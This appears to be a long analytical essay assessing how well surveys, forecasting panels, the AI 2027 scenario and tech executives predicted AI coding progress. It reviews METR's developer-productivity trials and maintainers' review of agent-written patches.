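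Their largest error was in expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (the current rate of income, scaled up to a year) of $16 billion at the end of 2025, when it was actually $30.4 billion. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that models become impressive as fast as the optimists expect but useful only as fast as the sceptics expect. Epoch AI's reviewer thought the survey largely supported this, apart from the revenue. Revenue was higher than even a group of enthusiasts had expected, which suggests that customers found the models useful.

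### LEAP

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a broader panel, LEAP, which surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The panel also includes superforecasters, people with unusually good records of forecasting geopolitical events. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, joined in August 2025 and has since scored his own forecasts and the panel's.

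His forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult contest problems, was 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast among experts, superforecasters and the public. Models reached 53% by the end of 2025, more than twice his forecast and a year earlier.

The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon were better, but again too slow. Most participants expected the 80% horizon to be three hours by the end of 2026, and models reached that in April. Todd had predicted six hours, which still looked about right in October.

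LEAP and the AI 2025 survey both covered FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In the winter of 2024–25, AI Digest's readers, a self-selected group of enthusiasts, expected a score of 40% by the end of 2025, and the actual score was about 40%. Todd later told LEAP that he expected 32% by the end of 2026, and most of LEAP's panel, which was chosen to represent a range of views, expected a lower score than he did. The panel's forecast was therefore more than a year too slow.

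### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story of the next few years in which AI automates programming and then AI research, and superintelligence follows by the end of 2027. The story contains many measurable predictions. Kokotajlo and his colleagues later stressed that 2027 had been their single most likely year, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

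The AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts for the first year of its AI 2027 scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). It found that, overall, events had moved about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

This figure depends on how the predictions are combined. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. If every prediction counts equally, the mean pace is 0.75 and the median 0.84. The project preferred to average by category so that computing power would not dominate, which gave a pace between 0.58 and 0.66.

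One of the worst predictions was for SWE-bench Verified. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. The best score was still 80.9% in February 2026 and had reached 97.0% by September, so models passed 85% between seven and fourteen months late.

The grade for time horizons depends on the version of the forecast. METR's 80% horizon moved at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the forecasting model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error. Readers who relied on the graph therefore saw a much more aggressive forecast than the model supported.

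OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the story's prediction, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion. AI's speedup of AI research was behind, mainly because the authors decided they had overestimated it at the start. Of all their predictions, this one is the most informative about useful programming and one of the hardest to measure.

A later assessment that Todd cites put the overall pace at 70% to 90% of the story's, so something the story places 12 months ahead would take between 13 and 17 months.

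### The forecasts side by side

The table gives the median or most common forecast for each group, except where it names Todd. For the researcher surveys, the outcome date is based on the looser readings described above.

| Forecast | Target date | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey: simple Python programs | 2026 | 2021 | too slow |
| 2019 survey: simple Python programs | 2029 | 2021 | too slow |
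| 2022 survey: simple Python programs | 2025 | 2021 | too slow, already done |
| 2023 survey: payment website | 2028 | arguably 2025 or 2026 | too slow |
| AI 2025: SWE-bench Verified at 88% | end of 2025 | 80.9% | too fast |
| AI 2025: RE-Bench at 1.1 | end of 2025 | 1.13 | about right |
| AI 2025: Cybench at 62% | end of 2025 | 82% | too slow |
| AI 2025: revenue of $16 billion | end of 2025 | $30.4 billion | too slow |
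| Todd on LEAP: LiveCodeBench Pro at 23% | end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 | too slow |
| LEAP: 80% horizon of 3 hours | end of 2026 | April 2026 | too slow |
| *AI 2027*: SWE-bench Verified at 85% | mid-2025 | 74.5% | too fast |
| *AI 2027*: all measurable predictions | end of 2025 | about 65% of the pace, later 70–90% | too fast |

### Why the forecasts missed

Todd blames much of his error on hedging. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress continued on the new trend.

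METR's growth rates show how large an error can result from splitting the difference between two trends. Time horizons grew about 3.6-fold a year on the long-run trend and nearly sevenfold on the recent one. A forecaster who chose a rate between them might have assumed fivefold growth. After two years, the forecast would be 25 times the starting point and the faster trend 48 times, so the forecast would have been about half the right answer. Hedging is still reasonable if the two trends seem equally likely, because a figure between them avoids the largest errors, and Todd would have looked wise if progress had slowed down.

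Todd's other mistake was to extrapolate low benchmark scores linearly. He now thinks of a rise from 2% to 4% as equal to one from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. Starting from 4%, three more gains of two points lead to 10%, while three more doublings lead to 32%. For higher scores, log-odds are the better scale.

Assuming linear progress helps explain why forecasts for new, difficult benchmarks were too low, but forecasting in log-odds would not have fixed the forecast for SWE-bench Verified. During 2025 the best scores on Cybench and on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, each rose by about 2.1 in log-odds, while the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 0.5. A rise of 2.1 from o3's 71.7% would have taken SWE-bench Verified above 95%, which is even further off than the forecast of 88%. Scores on different benchmarks can improve at very different rates in the same year, and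 near the top of the scale, flaws in the test affect scores as much as the models' ability does.

The AI 2025 survey first listed 55.0% as the best score on SWE-bench Verified, and AI Digest didn't update its reference figures until several weeks later. Some forecasters were still reasoning from 55.0% after o3 had scored 71.7%. Using the old score should have made their forecasts too low, but the median forecast was too high, so the old score can't be the main cause of that error.

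The outdated starting figure explains somewhat more of the error on revenue. The survey gave $4.7 billion, which was OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, which would have closed less than a quarter of the gap between the forecast and the result. Revenue actually grew almost fivefold.

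Forecasters can also overreact to a new result. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that o3 had already beaten the median FrontierMath forecast made before o3 was announced, a year ahead of the target date. People who answered after the announcement gave forecasts that were slightly too high. The survey's overall median was almost perfect, partly because these overestimates offset the earlier underestimates.

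### How sure were they?

A forecast can miss and still be reasonable if the forecaster was honest about the uncertainty. AI Digest let people add a range that they believed had an 80% chance of containing the result. About four in five of these ranges should then have been right. Epoch AI gives the actual shares:

| Question | Ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87.0% |
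| RE-Bench | 86.6% |
| FrontierMath | 76.5% |
| Cybench | 70.0% |
| AI company revenue | 57.7% |

The ranges for SWE-bench Verified were, if anything, slightly too wide. The median forecast missed by seven points, but most people's ranges included the actual score. Their ranges for revenue were much too narrow. Only 111 to 149 people gave a usable range for each question, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

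The AI researchers in 2022 did much worse. Alexander counts nine milestones that machines reached earlier than the researchers expected, and none that machines reached on time or late. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being reached that early. They were experts in building AI systems, but most had probably never thought about these dates before they took the survey.

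In the AI 2025 survey, forecasters who expected superhuman AI by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. They were no more accurate, however, and the later group's small advantage could easily be chance. One reason, Epoch AI suggests, is that a person can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still believe that machines are decades from doing every job, because benchmarks may be a poor measure of the ability to do those jobs.

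### Was almost everyone too slow?

Todd concluded in October 2026 that almost everyone had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months. In his ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and only company leaders were mostly too optimistic.

The researcher surveys and LEAP strongly support him. They cover different years and different people, and every coding forecast from them in the table predicted slower progress than occurred. One or two of the early forecasts could be considered accurate if their milestones were interpreted differently, but the LiveCodeBench Pro forecast could not, because there is a score and a date to check it against.

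The exceptions come mostly from people who already expected AI to advance very quickly. Both forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high, as was *AI 2027* overall. Ajeya Cotra's guess in March 2026 of a 100-hour horizon by the end of the year also looks too high, although her January forecast was too low. The small circle that writes most of the detailed forecasts about AI and programming has therefore made errors in both directions, so "almost everyone" fairly describes broad groups but not that circle.

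The fast forecasters made smaller errors, however. Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, even though events moved more slowly than in its scenario. Being a few months early on most predictions is a smaller error than forecasting 23% for December 2026 when the figure had reached 53% a year earlier.

Todd's choice of period also helps his case. A review at the end of 2025 would have found that the AI 2025 survey was close on most benchmarks and that *AI 2027* had forecast much faster progress than occurred. The AI Futures Project had pushed its expected dates back during that year. Progress in 2026 then made many of the cautious forecasts look worse. A review that began just before a slowdown could reach the opposite conclusion about the same forecasters.

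The *AI 2027* path that closely matched METR's measurements in early 2026 reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of a little over an hour in February. To reach 120 hours by December, the horizon would have to double almost seven times in ten months, or about every six weeks. METR's recent doubling times are between three and four and a half months. If Todd's six hours is roughly right, the *AI 2027* path will be too high by a factor of 20.

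The gap can grow so large so quickly because the forecast path steepens. During the first year it was almost indistinguishable from ordinary exponential growth, so a good grade for its 2025 predictions provided little evidence about the acceleration that the story depends on. A model with an 80% horizon of six hours can usually finish an assignment that takes a programmer most of a day, but someone still has to divide a three-week project into pieces of that size.

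## Company leaders' predictions and the record of AI use at work

In 2025 the heads of Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI made public predictions about AI doing a programmer's job, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg referred specifically to a mid-level engineer. In Todd's scoring, company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic. Their predictions are hard to judge right or wrong because the leaders rarely defined their terms.

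### Zuckerberg: "probably in 2025"

In January 2025 Zuckerberg told the podcaster Joe Rogan that "probably in 2025" Meta and the other companies working on the problem would have an AI that could "effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer" and write code. According to ITPro's *A sign of things to come in software development?* (2025), he expected the AI to be "really expensive to run" at first, and thought it would write much of the code in Meta's apps only once the cost had come down.

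Zuckerberg made a weaker claim to investors on 29 January, according to the transcript in Steiner's (2025) *Zuckerberg says he’s focused on growing Facebook’s ‘cultural influence’*. He expected 2025 to be the year when "it becomes possible to build" an agent with the "coding and problem-solving abilities of around a good mid-level engineer", which doesn't mean that anyone would have built one. Later in the call he said he didn't expect an "extremely widely deployed" AI engineer that year, and put the "much more dramatic change" in 2026 and beyond.

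Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, described more modest plans on the same call. A coding assistant was already helping Meta's engineers write code faster, and she expected Meta's models to start making some changes themselves, to automate tool updates and improve code quality. This kind of maintenance is only part of a mid-level engineer's job.

Mark Zuckerberg made a new prediction in *Mark Zuckerberg*, an interview Dwarkesh Patel published on 29 April 2025. He said that within "12 to 18 months", or by some point between late April and late October 2026, AI would write most of the code "going toward these efforts". He was talking about the agents Meta was building to advance research on Llama, its family of AI models. He meant an agent that takes a goal, runs tests, finds problems and writes better code than "the average very good person on the team", not autocomplete.

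Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg 'predicts' AI will write most of Meta's code* (2025) accused Zuckerberg of moving the goalposts, since the AI he had promised for 2025 would now arrive in mid-2026 at the earliest. This is only partly fair, because the two predictions were about different things and both could have come true on time. The January prediction was about what an AI could do, while the April one was about how much of the code for one research programme it would write, and to a higher standard. But the April prediction covered far less than "most of Meta's code", and it left unclear whether Zuckerberg still expected an AI that could work as a mid-level engineer by December.

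### Amodei: 90% of the code

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made two predictions about AI coding at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He thought the world was three to six months from the point "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code". The first prediction was for June to September 2025 and the second for March 2026.

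People who repeated the 90% figure often left out Amodei's next point, that the programmer would still have to specify what the program should do, settle the overall design, fit the new code to code others had written, and judge whether the design was secure. He expected AI to take over these "little islands" eventually, but he gave a date only for his prediction about writing code.

He also didn't say whose code he meant. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, so he was right that its share would rise. But "most" could mean 60% or 95%, and whether his timing was right depends on which. For the whole software industry, 90% by September 2025 is hard to believe. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a post quoted by Willison (2026), wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December" 2025.

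### Altman: from intern to experienced engineer

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closest to describing a mid-level programmer in an essay of February 2025. According to a podcast transcript on Coconote, the essay said that agents would "eventually" do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience at a top company can do, on tasks of up to a couple of days. They would need a lot of human supervision and would not have the biggest new ideas. The podcast's host had the feeling that "eventually" meant later that year, though the word sets no deadline.

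In June, Altman said at a conference held by the data company Snowflake that AI was "like an intern that can work for a couple of hours" and that "at some point" it would be like an experienced software engineer who can work for a couple of days. His quoted remarks contain no date, but Fore (2025), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI is ready for entry-level jobs*, reported that he expected this level of skill "in the coming months", and Maginative's *Sam Altman and Sridhar Ramaswamy Say the Quiet Part Out Loud* gave the timing as "soon".

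He could have given one. The best models then had a time horizon of about two hours at 50% success, which fits his comparison to an intern. Reaching two working days, or 16 hours, would take three doublings. At METR's long-run rate of about seven months per doubling, models would have reached 16 hours around March 2027. They passed that mark, still only at 50% success, between February and November 2026, so even a forecast based on the trend would have been too slow.

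Altman did give a date for another prediction, betting that "next year" agents would, in limited cases and small ways, help discover new knowledge or solve difficult business problems. BigDATAwire's *AI Agents To Drive Scientific Discovery Within a Year, Altman Predicts* (2025) turned this into a much stronger claim. His more careful original was easily right, as AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026.

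### What Meta reported

A year after the first prediction, Li said in Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (28 January 2026) that output per engineer had risen 30% since the beginning of 2025. Most of the rise came from agentic coding (giving whole tasks to agents), use of which had jumped in the last quarter. The heaviest users of the tools had increased their output by 80% in a year. Li expected growth to accelerate over the next six months.

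She didn't define output. It could mean finished features, merged changes or lines of code, and agents inflate some of these more than others. If an agent splits work that an engineer used to submit as one large change into three small ones, the number of changes triples while the product stays the same. The 80% is also hard to interpret because the engineers who adopted the tools most eagerly may have had the work best suited to them.

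The two figures together suggest that the gains were uneven. If a quarter of Meta's engineers were heavy users and everyone started with the same output, the heavy users would account for 20 of the 30 percentage points, and everyone else would have improved by only about 13%.

Meta's workforce also grew by 6% in 2025, to more than 78,800, and Li attributed the rise in pay costs to technical recruits, particularly in AI. This hiring gives no sign that agents were already filling engineers' jobs. It doesn't refute Zuckerberg's prediction either, since a company can hire more engineers because AI makes each of them more valuable.

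In early 2026 Meta planned a large reorganisation, partly to take advantage of AI. In May it laid off about 10% of its staff and moved roughly 7,000 people to teams focused on AI. On 2 July Katie Paul and Courtney Rozen of Reuters reported on a recording of a staff meeting at which Zuckerberg admitted that the bets behind the new structure "haven't come to fruition yet". Their story, published in The Jerusalem Post as *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected*, also quotes him as saying that agents had not "accelerated in the way that we expected" for at least four months.

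Zuckerberg was comparing progress since about March 2026 with the hopes Meta's executives had formed that winter, when they were "super optimistic" about tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code. He was not judging his January 2025 prediction. Agents could have kept improving and still disappointed anyone who expected their progress to accelerate. Zuckerberg now hoped for more significant benefits within three to six months, between October 2026 and January 2027.

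The layoffs are weak evidence too. Reuters reported that the restructuring was meant to help pay for AI infrastructure as well as to gain from AI-assisted work, so the number of jobs cut doesn't show how many jobs agents could do.

### How AI can write all the code and add little output

Amodei's 90% and Meta's 30% may seem to contradict each other, but both could be true of the same company. Suppose AI removes a share s of the time an engineer needs for each piece of work, and the rest takes as long as before. Output then rises by a factor of

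1 / (1 − s)

In Microsoft's mid-2024 survey, developers spent about 11% of their week on coding. If AI wrote all the code instantly, developers would save that 11% and their output would rise by only 12%. If AI also did all the debugging, which took another 9% of the week, output would rise by 25%. Meta's figure of 30% corresponds to saving about 23% of working time. These are rough comparisons between two companies, and they leave out the extra time people spend checking what the AI wrote.

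Amodei used similar arithmetic in 2026. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Call us whatever the hell you want’*, quotes him as saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, people do the remaining 10%, which expands to fill their time and multiplies their productivity by ten. The formula gives the same answer, since 1 / (1 − 0.9) is 10. But his 2025 prediction was about 90% of the code, rather than 90% of the job. By the Microsoft figures, automating that much of the code would raise output by about a tenth.

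The share of code written by AI also does not indicate who is responsible for it. For example, an engineer might spend a morning tracing a billing error to a rounding rule, then ask an agent to change the rule. If the agent writes 49 lines, mostly tests, and the engineer corrects one, AI has written 98% of the code. But the engineer found the fault, chose the fix and will be held responsible if customers are overcharged.

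AI's share of code can even rise without AI replacing any human work. If programmers still write 1,000 lines a week and agents add 9,000 lines of tests and small tools that nobody would otherwise have written, AI's share is 90%. Long-winded code from agents also raises the share, so a company that wanted to report a high figure would have little reason to make its agents concise.

### The speakers' interests

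All three men had something to gain from being believed. Zuckerberg repeated his forecast on a call with investors. *Meta gains after Zuckerberg predicts ‘really big year’ in AI* (Griffin, 2025) reports that Meta's shares then rose by up to 4.5%, though Zuckerberg had talked about much more than engineers. Altman praised Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, in the same talk as his intern comparison. Anthropic sells Claude Code. Meta's productivity figures also served its interests, since the company was under pressure to justify capital spending of up to $135 billion in 2026, according to Axios' *Zuck's vision for an AI-powered workforce* (2026).

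The executives' interests are a reason to treat their predictions with caution, but do not prove them wrong. The executives could also see unreleased models and internal results that outsiders could not. Their interests do not always favour bold predictions. In 2026 Altman said he was "delighted" to have been wrong about how quickly entry-level office jobs would disappear, and Osmonbekov points out that Altman and Amodei both softened their warnings about jobs as their companies prepared to sell shares to the public.

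Zuckerberg's remarks in July deserve somewhat more weight than his public forecasts, because he made them to staff and they were unflattering to Meta. But he was explaining why a painful reorganisation had not yet brought benefits, and blaming the pace of the technology was convenient.

### Why both sides could claim to be right

By early 2026, a supporter and a critic could both have cited what Zuckerberg told Rogan and claimed to have been right. They would have disagreed more about what he had promised than about what had happened.

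| Zuckerberg's words | The supporter's case | The critic's case |
|---|---|---|
| "we at Meta, as well as the other companies" | Anthropic had an agent that impressed even Meta's executives | Meta had spent 2025 rebuilding its own AI programme |
| "effectively" | Engineers could hand over whole tasks | Engineers still had to assign and check the work |
| "mid-level engineer" | The best model could finish tasks that take an experienced person about five hours | It failed about half of the tasks of that length |
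| "that can write code" | Writing code was all he had promised | Writing code is a small part of an engineer's job |

On the investor call, which the supporter can also cite, Zuckerberg promised only that it would become possible to build such an agent. He went further in the Rogan interview, saying the companies were "going to have" one, and the critic can cite that. Zuckerberg never referred to a job description. Using GitLab's, which lists reviewing colleagues' code and debugging live products among a mid-level engineer's duties, would have settled some of the disagreement.

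A prediction that could have been checked might read, "By 31 December 2025, Meta will have an AI agent that does as well as its mid-level engineers on this test."

1. An outside auditor picks 800 tasks at random from those that managers are about to give to engineers with two to six years' experience. A random half go to the agent and the rest to the engineers.
2. Both groups get the same descriptions and the same access to the codebase, and both may ask questions. Colleagues record the time they spend answering questions and reviewing the work.
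3. A task counts as done if reviewers who don't know who wrote the change accept it, and nobody has to undo or repair it within 60 days.
4. The agent passes if its share of finished tasks is at most five percentage points below the engineers' share and it takes up no more of their colleagues' time.
5. The auditor publishes the result by 31 March 2026, whatever it is.

If the agent and the engineers both truly succeed 80% of the time, the agent would fail this test through bad luck about 4% of the time, compared with about 19% if each group had only 100 tasks. A test of this size takes time and money, but Meta made $72.2 billion of capital investments in 2025 and could have afforded it.

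People could still argue about the five-point margin or the 60 days, but they would have to do so before the result came in, which is the main advantage of a written test.

### The case for the forecasters

These predictions were vague, but they were more useful than many careful ones. The AI researchers' 2023 forecast for a payment website was arguably two or three years too late. Someone who planned around Zuckerberg's date would have been ready too early, but probably by months rather than years.

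Programmers' accounts support this. Karpathy wrote in February 2026 that agents had "basically" worked since December, with much better quality and the ability to keep working through long tasks. Willison puts the turning point in November 2025. If they are right, something close to what Zuckerberg described arrived in the last weeks of the year he predicted, though from other companies. Li's account of a jump in the last quarter fits this timing. Karpathy and Willison are enthusiasts who follow the tools closely, so the typical programmer probably noticed the change later.

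Zuckerberg's fuller statement to investors was the most accurate prediction. He expected AI to be capable of mid-level programming in 2025, with little deployment that year and much larger changes from 2026. A year later, he still predicted that 2026 would be when AI "starts to dramatically change the way that we work". His July remarks suggest that the change inside Meta then came more slowly than he had hoped.

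The leaders deserve only limited credit for being right about the direction, because anyone who looked at the benchmarks in early 2025 could see that models were improving. Their main contribution was to say that the remaining distance was short. Some of their peers overstated the pace of change. ITPro reports that Matt Garman, head of Amazon's cloud business, suggested in September 2024 that most developers would not be coding within two years. Even if most developers stopped typing code by hand, they would still be needed, and Garman himself said that writing code was not a good engineer's main skill.

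### Accepted changes, but under supervision

Under reading (c), maintainers accept the model's changes and the model needs little supervision. Use at work supports the first part well, because companies put large amounts of AI-written code into products that people depend on, which they were not doing with GPT-4's code in March 2023.

The evidence for the second part is much thinner. Entrepreneur's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says AI Agents Are Like a Team* (2025) quotes Altman describing people whose job is now to assign work to agents, check its quality, work out how it fits together and give feedback. He meant this as a sign of progress, and it is one, but it also describes close supervision. Zuckerberg said in January 2026 that one "very talented person" could now do projects that used to need a big team, but he was describing a strong engineer with agents. An agent working alone might not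 manage any of those projects.

The supervisor contributes partly by understanding what the work is for. *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer* (ezyang, 2026) gives the example of asking an agent for a simple command-line calculator. Most people would be baffled if the agent also built a test suite, a crash reporter and a system for collecting usage data. But if they planned to release the calculator to the public, leaving out the tests would be negligent. The request is the same in both cases, so the agent has to know the purpose or ask about it. Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* argues that people overlook skills like this because they use them throughout the working day and never list them as tasks.

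More accepted code doesn't always lead to a better product, either. Zuckerberg told Patel about an earlier project to automate experiments on Meta's advertising system. The engineers already had more good ideas than they could test, because computing power was limited and each experiment needed hundreds of thousands or millions of users. An agent that proposed and coded more experiments would have lengthened the queue. It would have been useful only if its ideas were better on average than the ones the team's best people were already testing.

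## Trials with programmers and review of finished code

A programmer who supervises an AI spends time instructing it and checking its work, which may cancel out the time it saves. Researchers have tested this by timing programmers with and without AI. They have also asked project maintainers to judge finished code, which tests more directly whether an AI with a high benchmark score produces acceptable work.

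### A web server in less than half the time

In the best-known early trial, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), programmers did a single small task. They wrote an HTTP server, a program that answers requests from web browsers, in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot finished 55.8% faster than those without it. According to *Dear Diary* (2024), a later study of coding tools in the workplace, the trial involved 95 professional programmers and took place in spring 2022, when Copilot ran on Codex.

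At that rate, a job that takes 100 minutes without Copilot takes about 44 with it. An engineer who did all their work that much faster would produce 2.3 times as much.

Codex was far below the level of a mid-level programmer, failing most HumanEval problems on the first attempt. The trial shows that a tool that can't do the job alone can still save a lot of time, because the programmer can accept its good suggestions and ignore the rest.

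The task also suited Codex because programmers have written many small web servers, and a new one doesn't have to fit into an existing codebase. Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot, but a trial at ANZ, an Australian bank, also found a large benefit. *Dear Diary* gives the average productivity gain in the ANZ trial as 42%.

### Familiar code, 19% slower

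*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial that was much closer to ordinary work. Sixteen experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects that they had worked on for five years on average.

The developers described each task before starting it, and a random draw then decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Randomising by task meant that each developer worked both with and without AI, so the result could not be due to a few unusually fast people landing in one group.

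The table converts the forecasts and the result into minutes, for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast before the trial | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 119 minutes |

AI made the developers 19% slower, but afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the true effect could have been very small. A large speedup for these developers on these tasks is hard to reconcile with the data.

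In a note on how it communicates its research, METR (2025) considered people's inability to estimate their own speedup a much more robust finding than the slowdown itself. The misjudgement also matters more for forecasting, because many claims about AI at work rest on programmers' own estimates, and programmers in this trial estimated that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

### Why the two trials disagree

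The developers in METR's trial used far better models than Codex, so weak models can't explain why they gained less. Differences in the tasks and the developers are more likely causes.

The web server was a new program with a clear purpose. METR's developers had to change large projects with high quality standards, where a solution that works may still break the project's conventions. They also knew the code extremely well. Suppose a developer already knows which function to change and could finish in 40 minutes. With the AI, describing the problem takes 8 minutes, waiting takes 10, and checking and correcting the result takes 30. The total is 48 minutes, so the developer loses 8 minutes even if the AI's patch is decent.

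The tools also required different kinds of checking. Copilot in 2022 suggested code as the programmer typed, and a bad suggestion wasted a few seconds. Cursor could draft a whole change, which saved more typing but took longer to review. Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of their trial that might have contributed to the slowdown, including project size and the developers' moderate previous experience with AI tools.

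A mid-level programmer would probably fall between the two groups. Someone with four years' experience, two of them on the current project, has more to learn from a model than a developer who has maintained the same code for five years, but works on harder tasks than writing a simple web server.

The slowdown doesn't show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was worse than a mid-level programmer, either. An expert might lose as much time explaining the same task to a competent new colleague and reviewing the result. To compare the model with that colleague, METR would have needed a third condition in which the expert delegated the task to a person.

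### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories, and METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Developers | Period | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial (16) | February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
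| Returning developers (10) | from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers (47) | from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning developers went from a slowdown to an apparent speedup in less than a year. But both new intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable for estimating how much AI now helps.

The main problem was that developers had come to depend on AI. Some declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without it. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One compared going back to working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber.

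Another developer admitted avoiding issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. A few such omissions can hide a large gain. Suppose a developer has eight five-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference, and two tasks that AI shortens from 20 hours to two. The ten tasks take 80 hours without AI and 44 with it, a saving of 45%. If the developer withholds the two long tasks, the trial will show no saving.

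METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't say how long each task took. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR thinks most of these problems made AI look less useful than it was, and that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier.

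In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that participants thought AI had made them about three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. The difference is plausible because people use AI for extra jobs that they would not otherwise have considered worth the time.

The same respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, in the middle of the period when METR's trial measured a slowdown. The respondents and the trial's participants were different people doing different work, so both results could be right. But METR's staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgement, gave lower estimates than any other subgroup, which is a good reason to suspect that the other estimates were too high.

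Trials and surveys of this kind measure a person and an AI working together, so they cannot show when AI matches a programmer. If developers become twice as fast, the AI may be doing half of their tasks by itself, or it may be speeding up every task while needing constant correction. An employer deciding whether to hire another programmer needs to know which of these is happening.

### What maintainers rejected

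Reviewing finished patches tests AI agents without a human partner. METR (2026) hired four active maintainers to judge 296 patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, a program for running tests.

The patches came from five models and covered 95 tasks. Maintainers reviewed them on GitHub much as they would any other contribution, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave the main reason when they rejected one.

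METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68%. Standards may have changed since then, and reviewers disagree about details. The maintainers judged about 85% of the human patches to be at least 80% of the way to an acceptable change.

To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the human rate of 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would therefore get an adjusted rate of 50%.

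| Model | Tasks that passed the tests, out of 95 |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 |

On average, the models passed the tests on 56% of tasks, but their acceptance rate, adjusted for strict reviewers, was about 32%, or 24 percentage points lower. Even with this adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed would not have been merged. Without it, the gap between the two rates was 35 points.

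Some of the rejected patches worked but were verbose or ignored the project's style. Others passed every test but broke code elsewhere in the project or didn't fix the reported problem. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that didn't do what the issue asked. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 passed almost as many tests but wrote noticeably worse code than Anthropic's models.

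The comparison with people was unfair to the models because each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments from a reviewer and tries again. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and expects better prompting to solve many of the problems. The review was lenient in other respects. Maintainers ignored the lack of new tests, which they would usually require, and METR removed stray debugging files before showing them the patches.

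When METR counted every patch that was at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, the unadjusted gap shrank from 35 points to 24, which gives some idea of how much another round might help. This means many of the rejected patches were nearly good enough, but more needed substantial work.

Automatic tests can also reject valid patches. To check for this, METR had maintainers review patches that had failed the tests on 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one task. OpenAI had found many more faulty tests when it audited SWE-bench Verified, but it concentrated on tasks that a strong model kept failing, where such faults are most likely.

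Only four maintainers from three projects reviewed the code, and the results differed between projects. Across all three, the acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, which would mean the gap was widening, but for scikit-learn alone it was narrowing. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference in trend was only 4.1 points a year and could easily have been chance. There is good evidence that the gap exists, but very little on whether it is widening or narrowing.

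### Grading for merging

METR's reviewers had to read every patch, which is too slow for testing each new model. In *Introducing FrontierCode* (June 2026), Lu, Pan and colleagues presented a benchmark that turns maintainers' standards into reusable grading criteria. They work at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin.

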